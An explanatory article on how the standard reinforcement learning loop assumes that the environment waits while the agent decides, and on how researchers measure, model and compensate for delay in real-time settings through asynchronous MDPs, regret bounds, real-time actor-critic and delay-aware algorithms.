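# The turn-taking assumption in reinforcement learning, and agents in a world that does not wait

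## What the standard reinforcement learning loop assumes about time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with, such as a chessboard, a simulated car or a warehouse floor, is called the environment. In the standard form of the problem, the two take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent has chosen an action and taken it. Chess without a clock works this way. On a road, other cars keep moving while the computer chooses an action, so an action that suited the situation when the computer began may be wrong by the time it is taken. Researchers call the first arrangement turn-based or synchronous interaction, and the second real-time or asynchronous interaction.

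### The loop, and the function that makes the world wait

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set out the usual model in a chapter titled *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of the environment's situation, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward, together with the next state. The interaction leaves a trail like this:

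S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions, and it is now often a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The environment is modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on s and a, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

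The assumption about time is easy to miss because no symbol stands for it. The agent looks at s to choose a, and the environment then applies a to that same s. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into the open by writing down what the combination of environment and policy does at each turn. With a finite set of actions their definition comes to

κ(s′ | s) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

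where κ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The state that goes into π and the state that goes into p are identical. A policy that needs a microsecond and a policy that needs a week have the same κ, provided they choose the same actions. The pause runs in both directions, too: in their definition the agent stands idle until the next observation arrives.

Software carries the same assumption into practice. Gymnasium is a widely used Python library that gives environments a common interface, and the central function in Gymnasium's *Env* documentation is step(). It takes an action, runs the environment forward by one time step, and returns the new observation, the reward and some flags that tell whether the episode is over. With the bookkeeping left out, an agent's whole life looks like this:

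```
obs = env.reset()
while not finished:
    action = policy(obs)                       # takes as long as it takes
    obs, reward, finished = env.step(action)   # only now does anything move
```

The environment does not change between calls to step(). If the policy takes an hour to choose an action, a falling pole stays in the same position for that hour. An environment can declare a frame rate, but the frame rate is used for rendering and does not limit how long the agent can take.

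### The same loop with a clock

Taking the pause away requires two additions, a timer and a rule for what happens when the timer runs out first. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, who train language models to play arcade games under time pressure, print pseudocode for both loops. A real-time version in the notation above would be:

```
obs = env.reset()
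while not finished:
    start policy(obs) in the background, unless it is still busy
    wait(step_time)                            # the environment sets this
    if an answer is ready:  action = answer
    else:                   action = DEFAULT
    obs, reward, finished = env.advance(action)
```

The environment now moves every step_time seconds, whatever the agent is doing. If the agent misses a deadline, the default action replaces its answer at the current step, and the late answer is based on an outdated observation (a stale state). Schneider and colleagues point out that if the interval is long enough for the policy to always finish in time, the DEFAULT branch never runs and the second loop becomes equivalent to the first. Whether a task is turn-based therefore depends on both the task and the agent's speed.

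Whoever builds the system has to pick a default action that the agent can survive. Schneider and colleagues use an explicit null action. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fallback to the environment and notes that it is typically a "no-op", a command to do nothing. But giving no command usually still has consequences. In the arcade game Snake, a snake that gets no command keeps moving straight ahead, possibly into a wall. Alex's Notes, a set of study notes on Russell and Norvig's general AI textbook, says that an agent that deliberates in a changing environment is in effect deciding to do nothing. A safe default is much easier to find for some machines than for others. In the tutorial on PyPI's *Real-Time Gym* page, which documents a package for running Gymnasium environments on robots and live video games, the default for a small drone is zero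 velocity. The drone then stays where it is, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do in flight.

That package also hides most of this from the programmer. Its step() function waits until the next real time step begins, sends the action, and returns a new observation, so the policy can compute during the step. If the agent calls step() too late, the old time step times out and a new one starts from that moment. The agent's code is still the same short turn-based loop as before, although the environment no longer waits for the agent.

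### Hallway World

*Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how computation can reduce reward even when the policy is perfect. The agent starts near the bottom of a corridor. Further up, an opening on the left leads to the goal. The agent has two actions, move up and move left, and each keeps it moving at constant speed until it switches to the other action, hits a wall or reaches the goal. Hitting a wall stops the agent and incurs a 1-point penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode with a penalty proportional to how long the episode lasted. The agent can observe only whether there is a wall on its left.

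The best policy is to go up while there is a wall and go left as soon as there isn't. The only difficulty is timing the switch.

Travnik and colleagues consider an agent that uses SARSA, a classic algorithm that keeps an estimate of long-run reward for every pair of state and action and corrects one estimate at each step. Its loop has four parts, each taking time t_c: act, observe, choose the next action, and learn from the previous one. In the best case, the opening appears exactly as the agent observes. The agent must still choose and learn before it can act, so it keeps travelling upwards and turns 2t_c late. In the worst case, the opening appears just after an observation. The agent then spends 4t_c choosing, learning, acting and observing before it sees the opening, and another 2t_c choosing and learning before it can turn, so it turns about 6t_c late.

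In an invented example where the agent moves at one metre per second and t_c is 0.05 seconds, the agent overshoots the edge of the opening by 10 centimetres at best and 30 at worst. With t_c at 0.3 seconds, it overshoots by at least 60 centimetres. If the opening is half a metre wide and the wall resumes above it, the agent then turns left into the wall, and neither of its two actions can take it back down.

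The policy is already the right one, so improving it would not help. Performance drops as the agent spends more time choosing and learning, "irrespective of how these components are performed", as Travnik and colleagues put it. To isolate the effect of time, they redefined the task so that each action moved the agent a fixed distance, as in an ordinary turn-based environment, and compared SARSA with a reordered version that acts before it learns. Both reached the same policies and the same performance, so the order of operations matters only when the world keeps moving.

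Hallway World also shows a problem with using an MDP to describe the environment. "Turn left on seeing the gap" leads to the goal on a fast computer and into the wall on a slow one. The function p is supposed to describe the environment, but here it also depends on the agent's processor, which the state does not record. Moving a trained policy to slower hardware therefore changes the decision problem, even though the corridor is the same.

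### Where the assumption holds and where it breaks

General AI courses teach this distinction as static versus dynamic environments. Students at the University of Basel learn to ask whether an environment's state stays the same while the agent considers its next action. The National University of Singapore adds a middle category, "semidynamic", for environments that stay the same while the agent's score changes with time. In a table in *Environment types*, from the same university, chess without a clock is static, chess with a clock is semidynamic, and taxi driving is dynamic. Muppidi and colleagues built agents for semidynamic environments, using timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, where the board stays the same while a player thinks but the player's clock runs down.

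Plenty of useful work is static. A file that only the agent edits will be the same after ten minutes of reasoning, and Schneider and colleagues count coding and most computer use as naturally static. But a file that other people are editing at the same time, or a web page that shows the last few seats on a flight, can change while the agent is reasoning.

The assumption can also be false and do no harm, if the agent is quick enough. In the Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake experiments of Muppidi and colleagues, one pass through the policy network takes roughly 2 milliseconds, while the game advances about every 110 milliseconds. The policy uses less than 2% of a frame, so treating its answer as instantaneous has almost no effect. But if the same agent, on the same hardware, runs a tree search for up to four frames before it moves, the ghosts in Pac-Man will have moved by the time the search finishes.

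The assumption that the world waits while an agent chooses an action clearly fails for physical machines and live markets. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the Montreal AI institute Mila, gives the example of two robot cooks whose omelette burns if they deliberate too long. It lists autonomous vehicles and financial trading among the areas where responsiveness is critical, and uses live video games for its tests. Researchers have long avoided the problem in two ways, which Ramstedt and Pal call "tricks": they pause the simulator while the agent selects an action, or they make sure that selection takes negligible time. Keeping selection time negligible stops working as models grow. Pausing works only in a simulator, and it changes the task. According to *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), pausing a game during inference turns a real-time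 game into a turn-based one, so a good score on the paused version doesn't measure performance on the real-time game.

### How the assumption settled in

The turn-taking assumption began as a deliberate choice. Cart-pole, the task of keeping a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right, goes back to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson and is still a standard exercise. According to Travnik and colleagues, the designers had the original agent act at fixed intervals short enough that the pole could never fall further between two actions than the agent could correct.

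Sutton and Barto's textbook treats time more abstractly. In a footnote, they restrict themselves to discrete time to keep things simple, but they write that time steps "need not refer to fixed intervals of real time" and can be any successive stages of deciding and acting. This generality is part of what made the framework so widely applicable, but it also leaves out what the world does while the agent is between stages. Sutton and Barto come close to this question in their example of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They say the agent needs low-latency information about the positions and velocities of the joints to make fast, smooth movements, but they don't say how long the agent may take to process that information.

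Robotics researchers had run into the problem by then. Travnik and colleagues cite work from 2012 and 2015 on the importance of short reaction times, including an architecture that ran its computations in parallel because existing model-based planning methods took too long between actions. They added the general diagnosis that the standard models leave out the fact that the environment can change while the agent computes. Sutton is an author of the 1983 paper, the textbook and this diagnosis. In a master's thesis on another subject, *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, Zhao (2020) gave the assumption a clumsy but accurate name, the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption".

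Travnik and colleagues blame the MDP itself for the assumption that the world waits, along with the semi-MDP, a variant in which the time between decisions can vary. Ramstedt and Pal instead blame the way people use MDPs. Their criticism seems more precise, because they also prove that an MDP can represent a one-step delay if its state includes the action already chosen but not yet carried out. An MDP can model a world that keeps changing while the agent chooses, but whoever defines the MDP has to include that change.

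Introductions published in 2026 mostly don't mention the assumption that the world waits while the agent chooses. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the loop as a cycle of state, action, reward and new state, without saying how long the agent takes to choose. The book's running example is a drone that serves a mobile network, with moving users and a draining battery, but its section on the timescales of network control comes more than 350 pages after the loop. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the environment likewise moves to its new state after receiving the action. That is right for mathematics, since a half-finished proof does not change by itself. It is less obviously right for robot arms and vehicles, which are among the intended applications in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). That book adopts discrete time because measurements often come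 at discrete points. The simplification is reasonable for a first chapter, but it can cause problems for readers who go on to build a robot with the same loop.

### "Asynchronous" training is something else

A well-known family of methods is called "asynchronous" but still makes the turn-based assumption in full. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. A3C runs many learners at once on one machine, each with its own copy of the game. The paper's comparison on Atari games used 16 processor cores. Each learner sends corrections to a shared neural network without waiting for the others. Because the learners are in different parts of the game at any moment, their combined experience is more varied, which steadies the training. A3C beat the best earlier results on Atari in half the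 training time.

The word "asynchronous" describes how the learners exchange weights and corrections with the shared network. A learner may compute a correction from weights that the others have since changed, but its observation of the game is never out of date. In the pseudocode that Mnih and colleagues give for a single learner, the agent takes an action and then receives the new state, as in the waiting loop. If one of the 16 learners were suspended for a minute, its game would still be on the same frame when it resumed.

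## Measuring the delay and what it costs

In Hallway World, every part of the agent's loop takes the same time, so the overshoot is easy to work out. In real systems, sensors and motors add their own delays, and the total varies from one action to the next. Researchers have to measure the delay before they can say how much it reduces the agent's reward.

### Where the time goes

Up to five stages separate an event from the agent's effect on it: sensing, transmission (of the observation to the agent and of the command back), inference, any learning update that runs before the action is sent, and actuation (the time the machinery takes to respond). *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) uses a coarser split into observing, computing and applying. The finer split is more useful for reducing the delay, because a faster processor doesn't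 speed up a slow radio link.

Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, timed several of these stages on a UR5, an industrial robot arm that had to learn to move its fingertip to random targets. The arm's controller reports the state of the joints every 8 milliseconds, so an event can go unreported for that long. To measure the lag between a command and the motors' response, they sent the arm random commands and found the time shift at which the motor signals best matched them. The shift was two packets (roughly 16 milliseconds) for the motors' target torque and three (roughly 24 milliseconds) for the measured current. Their learning updates were slow, so they ran them between attempts, when the arm had no target to reach.

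The average delay can hide large variation. The controller sends a packet every 8 milliseconds, so the average gap between arrivals must be about the same over a wired connection and over Wi-Fi. But across 10,000 packets, the gap stayed between 7.8 and 8.6 milliseconds on the wired connection and ranged from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. Learning was significantly worse over Wi-Fi.

Where a delay occurs can matter more than its size. Mahmood and colleagues added random delays to the wired setup, one stage at a time. Delays averaging 80 milliseconds in updating the action made learning clearly worse, while delays averaging only 2 milliseconds in sending commands to the arm prevented learning entirely. The arm takes commands every 8 milliseconds, so even slight irregularity in their timing probably disturbs the motion itself.

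The order of the delays is worth recording too. Wikman and colleagues logged 100,000 Wi-Fi delays in a library and another 100,000 in an office, and found that slow packets came in clusters. Ten slow packets in a row would produce the same histogram as ten scattered over a minute, but they leave a robot without fresh commands for much longer at a stretch.

Dividing the total delay by the environment step time gives the delay in steps. Wikman and colleagues round up, because an action that misses one step has to wait for the next. A robot with a 20-millisecond step and a total delay of 35 milliseconds is therefore two steps behind. Cutting the delay by 10 milliseconds would still leave it two steps behind, while cutting 15 would reduce that to one.

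### Throughput and reaction time

A system can deliver many actions per second and still respond slowly to each observation. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe an agent copied onto several machines. Together the copies keep up with incoming observations, but each response takes as long as it did on one machine.

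The same thing can happen inside a single neural network. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) run all the layers of a network at once, like stations on an assembly line, with each layer processing a different observation. If there are N layers and each takes time δ, the network produces an action every δ, but each action is based on an observation that is Nδ old. Three layers at 20 milliseconds each give 50 actions per second, each based on an observation 60 milliseconds old.

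Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, built an agent with this profile on purpose. To make the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee a fair contest against people, they held each of the agent's actions in a queue before it reached the game. In one version the agent acted every 2 frames and each action waited 7 turns, for a delay of 14 frames. An event can also fall between two of the agent's observations, which adds half a frame on average. At 60 frames per second, the total reaction time is about 242 milliseconds, close to the roughly 250 an average person needs to react to something they see. But the agent could still take 1,800 actions a minute, while top players of StarCraft, a game famous for fast clicking, rarely exceed 400.

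A policy can also have the opposite profile, with fast responses but infrequent observations. If it takes 5 milliseconds to choose an action but observes the world only once a second, it reacts almost instantly to an event that happens just before an observation, but takes about a second to react to one that happens just after.

### An MDP with a default policy

To put a price on these delays, the model has to include what happens when the agent has no answer ready. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, add one item to the standard model. Their asynchronous MDP is

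⟨S, A, p, r, β⟩

where S, A, p and r are the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP. The new item, β, is the default policy, which chooses the default action. During a default step the environment moves according to

p^β(s′ | s) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) β(a | s)

This has the same form as Ramstedt and Pal's κ, with the default policy in place of the agent's.

Three durations determine which problem the agent faces: the environment step time, the inference time, and the time between the agent's successive actions. All three may vary at random. Combined with the asynchronous MDP, they produce what Riemer and colleagues call an induced delayed semi-MDP. It is a semi-MDP because several environment steps pass between the agent's decisions. It is delayed because each action takes effect some steps after the observation that led to it, and the default policy supplies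 the action at steps when none has arrived from the agent. The best achievable reward in this problem is in general lower than in the original one. Choosing a larger network or a slower chip increases the inference time and therefore changes the decision problem.

### Three ways to lose reward

Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some ideal. Here the ideal is the best policy acting at every single environment step. Riemer and colleagues prove that real-time regret splits into three parts:

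regret = learning + inaction + delay

In simpler notation than theirs, let T be the time that has passed, m the average environment step time and g the average gap between the agent's actions, so that T/g is the number of actions so far. Let k be the inference delay, which is inference time divided by environment step time, rounded up. Finally, let q measure how predictable the environment is. For every state and action, take the probability of the likeliest next state; q is the lowest of these values. The bounds are:

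- Learning: Ω( √(T/g) )
- Inaction: Θ( (T/g) × (g − m)/m )
- Delay: Ω( (T/g) × E[1 − q^k] )

Ω means that the worst-case loss is at least the given expression, up to a constant factor, and Θ means that the expression is also an upper bound on the loss. E is the average over the varying values of k.

Learning regret comes from exploring and making mistakes, and turn-based agents have it too. The bound assumes that the agent learns from every action it takes. Inaction regret comes from steps that used the default action. In its formula, (g − m)/m is the number of default steps between two of the agent's actions. Delay regret comes from actions chosen for an earlier state. The term q^k is the chance that the most likely outcome happens k times in a row, so 1 − q^k is the chance that something else has happened by the time the action takes effect.

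In a game running at about 60 frames per second, a policy that needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action takes 6 frames. If a single process runs all the inference, the agent acts on one frame in 6 and the default action is used on the other 5. The delay term, 1 − q⁶, is about 6% when q is 0.99 and about 47% when q is 0.9.

With a single process, the 6% applies only to the one frame in six on which the agent acts, so nearly all the loss comes from inaction. Running enough copies of the same 100-millisecond policy at staggered times would let the agent act on every frame. Each action would still be based on an observation 100 milliseconds old, so the 6% or 47% would then apply to every frame.

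### Why inaction never fades

An agent that acts alone and makes one decision at a time cannot deliver actions faster than it computes them, so the gap g is at least the inference time. The inaction loss per second then simplifies to 1/m − 1/g, which is frames per second minus actions per second. In the example, the agent does not control 60 − 10 = 50 frames every second.

Learning regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, so the regret per second becomes negligible over time. After an hour, the agent has taken 36,000 actions, whose square root is about 190. In the same hour, the default action has run on 180,000 frames. After a hundred hours, the square root has grown tenfold and the number of default-action frames a hundredfold. More training improves the agent's choice of action on the frames it controls but has no effect on the other frames.

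Larger models quickly make this worse. Riemer and colleagues ran policy networks of four sizes on ordinary processor cores, one core per process, and used the Game Boy's rate of roughly 60 frames per second as the clock. The first two columns below contain their measurements, and the values in the other columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Parameters in the policy | Frames per action | Frames left to the default action | Delay term at q = 0.99 | Delay term at q = 0.9 |
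|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 80% | 5% | 41% |
| 10 million | 8 | 88% | 8% | 57% |
| 100 million | 70 | 98.6% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | about 596 | 99.8% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

The largest network takes about ten seconds to choose one button press. Even if it acted on every frame, a world with q at 0.99 could change so much during those ten seconds that the network's actions would be almost useless. Faster hardware would change the figures in every row, so the table doesn't show what models of a given size can do in general.

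### What the bounds leave out

Those percentages describe environments that the proofs construct to be as unfavorable to the agent as possible, so they aren't forecasts. For inaction, the environment has two states, one that gives 1 point and one that gives nothing. Any action by the agent leads to the first, and the default action always leads to the second. For delay, the states form a ring, and each has its own correct action. The environment stays in the same state with probability q and otherwise moves to the next, where the previously correct action is wrong.

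In real tasks the default action is often harmless. Riemer and colleagues tested agents on battles and catching encounters from Pokémon Blue, where a player who does nothing loses little but time. The game can also take up to 17 frames to respond to a button, so acting on every frame gains little. The single-process agent fell behind with the 100-million-parameter network, which acted once every 70 frames, but the differences were much smaller for networks that acted every 5 or 8 frames. In Tetris, where the pieces keep falling, single-process agents with a million parameters or more could not beat random play.

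Predictability matters just as much. In the Atari game Krull, agents surpassed human scores despite long delays because the game is predictable enough. In Boxing, the opponent moves very erratically, and Riemer and colleagues found it hard to reach human level with a delay of only 3 frames. The number q is a crude measure of predictability, since it depends on the single least predictable situation in the environment, even one that hardly matters. In an appendix, Riemer and colleagues give a tighter version that ignores changes that leave the best action the same, so a cloud changing shape would no longer count as a loss for a driving agent.

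The delay bound also doesn't account for the harm caused by irregular timing. With q at 0.9, the bound is 47% for a fixed delay of 6 steps, but only 39% for a delay that is 1 step half the time and 11 steps the other half, though the average delay is the same. In the experiments on the UR5, however, variable delays hurt learning. The formula leaves out the difficulty of choosing an action without knowing when it will take effect.

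The policy an algorithm finds can also be worse than the best possible one. In a fully deterministic environment, q is 1 and the bound's delay term is zero, because a perfect policy could calculate the present from the past if it knew which of its earlier actions had not yet taken effect. Anokin and colleagues point out that without this information, even a deterministic environment looks random to the learner, and its apparent rules shift as the policy changes. Agents can therefore lose a lot of reward to delay even in deterministic simulators.

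### Adding delay on purpose

Since the bounds cannot predict the cost for a particular task, the practical alternative is to measure it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, suggested adding delays to existing environments and relating the size of the delay to the total reward. A queue between the agent and an ordinary turn-based simulator is enough:

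```
queue = deque([DEFAULT] * d)           # d = steps of delay to add
obs = env.reset()
while not finished:
    queue.append(policy(obs))          # newest action joins the back
    obs, reward, finished = env.step(queue.popleft())   # oldest one runs
```

Running this for d = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and plotting the reward against d, measures only the effect of old observations. To measure the effect of low throughput, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues let the agent choose an action once every few steps and repeat it in between. Both curves are worth drawing because the two problems have different remedies. Labeling the horizontal axis in milliseconds helps because delays measured on the real system can then go on the same plot.

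The measured effect of delay depends on whether the agent is retrained at each delay and on how much randomness the simulator contains. Testing a finished policy at several delays measures how well it copes with a slower machine, while retraining it at each delay measures how much of the lost performance learning can recover. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) trained an agent designed for delays at 10 steps and evaluated it at 5 to 15. It did better at delays shorter than 10 steps, so for that method the length of the delay mattered more than the mismatch between training and evaluation. Wikman and colleagues used MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator, and added 5% noise to the actions so that delay would affect even an ideal policy.

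In published experiments, scores mostly fall as the delay grows. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with delays from 0 to 333 milliseconds, and gave them the list of queued actions. Scores dropped significantly with longer delays in five of the games, while the results for Ms. Pacman were mixed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms on four simulated control tasks, from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid walk, with actions or observations delayed by up to 20 steps. Both kinds of delay did similar damage. Delaying only the reward did much less, and it generally took about 100 steps to cause a significant drop. When they made agents repeat actions, a four-legged walker coped better than the pole or a two-legged walker, although it has more joints to control, which they attributed to its stability.

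In some tasks, performance does not fall as the delay grows. Anokin and colleagues varied the time per layer from 1 to 4 environment steps on four simulated walking and hopping robots. Their best design, which lets new observations skip some of the layers, lost no performance on the one-legged Hopper at any setting. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, a similar agent scored about 7,900 at 1 step per layer, compared with about 11,700 for an ordinary agent without delay.

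The algorithm can also cause a steep curve. Wikman and colleagues replayed their recorded library Wi-Fi delays to agents controlling a simulated four-legged robot. A standard algorithm that ignored the delay scored 168, while their own method, which adapts to it, scored 4,381. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that generic methods performed much worse under delay, while methods designed for delay came close to the results obtained without it. When the curve is steep, a delay-aware algorithm is therefore worth trying before buying faster hardware.

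## Writing the delay into the decision problem

Most algorithms designed for delay change the decision problem by expanding the state to include actions that the agent has chosen but that haven't taken effect yet.

### Why the observed state is no longer enough

Suppose a robot on a line has to stop at position 0. At each step it can move one place left, move one place right, or stay. Without delay, "move toward 0, and stay once you are there" is a perfect policy. Now suppose each action takes effect one step after the robot chooses it. The robot starts at position 1, with "stay" as the pending action, and follows the same policy:

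| Step | Position | Action taking effect | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | stay | left |
| 1 | 1 | left | left |
| 2 | 0 | left | stay |
| 3 | −1 | stay | right |
| 4 | −1 | right | right |
| 5 | 0 | right | stay |
| 6 | 1 | stay | left |

Step 6 is the same as step 0, so the robot goes back and forth forever. It first goes wrong at step 1. It is at position 1, as it was at step 0, but a move to the left is already on its way, so it should choose "stay". A rule that depends only on the position gives the same action at both steps.

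The robot's position alone is therefore no longer a Markov state, because the next position also depends on the pending action. The problem is easy again once the robot knows that action, because it can work out where the pending action will take it and choose an action that suits that position.

Learning algorithms have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for controlling simulated robots, with a one-step delay. SAC's results were close to random when it received only the observation, but it learned the task when it also received the pending action.

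### The real-time MDP

Ramstedt and Pal turned this repair into a general model. They start from any ordinary MDP, called E, and give the agent exactly one time step to choose an action. While the environment carries out the pending action a, the agent uses s and a to choose the next action, a′. Both finish at the same moment:

κ(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s, a)

In the turn-based formula, p depends on the action the policy has just chosen. Here p depends on the old action a instead, so the new action a′ can't affect the environment until the following step.

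To connect this to existing theory, Ramstedt and Pal build a second environment, the real-time MDP, written RTMDP(E). It has these parts:

- A state is a pair (s, a), where a is the pending action.
- The available actions are the same as in E. The newly chosen one is written â.
- The next state is (s′, â), where s′ comes from p(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is r(s, a), which doesn't depend on â.
- The first pending action is some fixed default.

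In a simulator that holds delayed actions in a queue, the whole change amounts to calling policy(obs, queue) instead of policy(obs).

Two theorems connect the real-time and turn-based settings. They concern the stream of states and rewards that a policy and an environment produce together, called a Markov reward process (MRP). TBMRP is the stream from turn-based interaction, and RTMRP is the stream from real-time interaction. The first theorem is

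RTMRP(E, π) = TBMRP(RTMDP(E), π)

A policy that acts on E in real time produces the same stream as the same policy taking turns with RTMDP(E). In the proof for a finite set of actions, the turn-based formula for RTMDP(E) sums over every action â that the agent might choose, but only the term where â equals the next pending action a′ remains. That term is p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s, a), which is the real-time formula. Any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can therefore run on a real-time problem.

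The second theorem goes the other way:

TBMRP(E, π) ∝ RTMRP(TBMDP(E), π)

Here ∝ means that the stream on the right contains the one on the left. TBMDP(E) is a copy of E with an added marker b that switches between 0 and 1 at every step. When b is 0, the agent chooses an action while the environment stays fixed, and when b is 1, the environment applies that action. The agent also chooses actions when b is 1, but they have no effect. Skipping every other step leaves ordinary turn-based interaction, so the real-time framework can represent chess using twice as many steps.

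RTMDP(E) is mathematically the one-step case of the constant-delay MDP, an older model that Walsh, Nouri and colleagues studied in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*. Ramstedt and Pal kept a separate name because the older model describes delays outside the agent, such as a slow link, while theirs describes the time the agent needs to choose an action. In their model, an agent that finishes early has to wait for the next observation, and an agent that needs longer than one step has to split its computation into stages that each fit into one.

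### Using what the designer already knows

SAC can run on RTMDP(E) without modification, but Ramstedt and Pal found that it does worse there than on E. The reason lies in how it learns. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the long-run reward q of taking an action in a state. It learns off-policy, meaning from a memory of past experience that older versions of the policy collected. Leaving out discounting, the critic's target in the real-time MDP is

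q(s, a, â) = r(s, a) + E[ q(s′, â, â′) ]

The new action â affects neither the reward r(s, a) nor the next state s′. It first has an effect one step later, inside the second q. SAC therefore needs two updates instead of one to learn how an action affects the reward. It also has to learn from data that the action it chooses now will be the pending action at the next step, even though the designer already knows this.

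Real-Time Actor-Critic (RTAC), Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, has this knowledge built in. Its critic estimates the value v of a state and pending action together:

v(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ v(s′, â) ], with â drawn from π(· | s, a)

The memory contains transitions from (s, a) to s′. The action â that the agent chose during a transition had no influence on s′, so RTAC can discard it, let the current policy choose again, and pair the new action with the recorded s′. This would be a mistake in a turn-based problem, because a different action might have led to a next state that the memory doesn't contain. In this technique, which Ramstedt and Pal call partial simulation, the algorithm simulates the known part of the world and takes the rest from experience.

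The value v(s, a) doesn't require the actor's new choice as an input, so one network can serve as both actor and critic.

Ramstedt and Pal compared the algorithms on six MuJoCo tasks, with eight training runs per task. In the real-time versions, RTAC learned much faster than SAC and reached higher rewards. In four of the six tasks, including the two hardest (the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid), RTAC with the delay beat SAC without it. The same happened in two simulated driving tasks, with four runs each. The driving agent received a 256-by-64-pixel grayscale image and the car's velocity, and it controlled the steering, gas and brake.

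A delay can't raise the best achievable reward, so some other difference between the algorithms must explain why RTAC outperformed undelayed SAC. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that the shared network is responsible. A version of RTAC with separate networks also did better than SAC in real time, which they took as evidence that the new critic matters too. But when Ramstedt and colleagues later repeated the one-step comparison without the shared network or a normalization technique used in the original experiments, RTAC did only slightly better than SAC. For a one-step delay, adding the pending action to the state seems to matter far more than the choice between these two algorithms.

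### Longer delays

With a delay of d steps, d actions are always pending, and the augmented state is (s, a₁, …, a_d). *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) presented this construction long before the real-time MDP. The paper covers delays in observations, actions and costs (rewards with the sign reversed). Whether the delays are constant or random, the result is an MDP without delay that differs from the original only in the size of its state space. Observation delays and action delays have the same effect on the agent, so a 2-step observation delay and a 3-step action delay together require a queue of 5 actions.

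The difficulty is the size of the state space. With 4 actions and a 6-step delay, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible queues of pending actions, so an environment with 100 states would have 409,600 augmented states. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* proves that policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can need a number of rounds on the augmented MDP proportional to |S| × |A|^d, the number of augmented states. In the maze experiments of Derman and colleagues, an agent that kept a table entry for every augmented state ran out of memory at delays beyond 15 steps, where four actions give more than a billion queues.

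If a neural network replaces the table, six pending actions are six more inputs, so the network's input grows in proportion to the delay. But the network still needs data to learn what the different queues lead to. On a noisy version of cart-pole, Derman and colleagues found that a network with the queue as input did moderately well up to a delay of 15 steps and failed beyond that. On Atari games with a 25-step delay, it did no better than a network that ignored the delay.

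### Predicting the present

The agent can also use the queue to predict the state in which its next action will take effect, and choose as if there were no delay. For the robot on the line, this turns "position 1, left pending" into "position 0", and the original policy works again. Walsh and colleagues proved that planning with a constant delay is hard in general but easier in special cases, such as deterministic environments. Their algorithm, Model Based Simulation, estimates the most likely present state and uses that estimate to choose an action.

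Derman and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in an algorithm called Delayed-Q. A forward model predicts the next state from a state and an action. The agent starts from the latest observation, applies the model once for each pending action, and chooses an action for the final predicted state. During training, the algorithm pairs each action with the state in which it took effect, so the part that chooses actions learns as if there were no delay.

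In 39 of 42 experiments, Delayed-Q did better than both an agent that ignored the delay and one that added the queue to its input. The tests covered mazes, two tasks with poles and links, and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. In the maze, the number of training episodes needed to reach a set score grew exponentially with the delay for the agent with the queue in its table, but only linearly for Delayed-Q. The Atari results are weaker evidence because the agent used the game simulator itself as its forward model, and few agents outside a simulator have a model that good. On noisy cart-pole, where the agent learned its own model, a perfect model could have raised the reward by an estimated 20 to 30%.

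Prediction also fails when the possible outcomes are very different. Derman and colleagues describe an object that drifts away from the center with growing momentum, either to the left or to the right. After a long delay it is almost certainly far from the center, but the average of its possible positions is exactly the center. An agent that plans for that average plans for a position the object will hardly ever be in.

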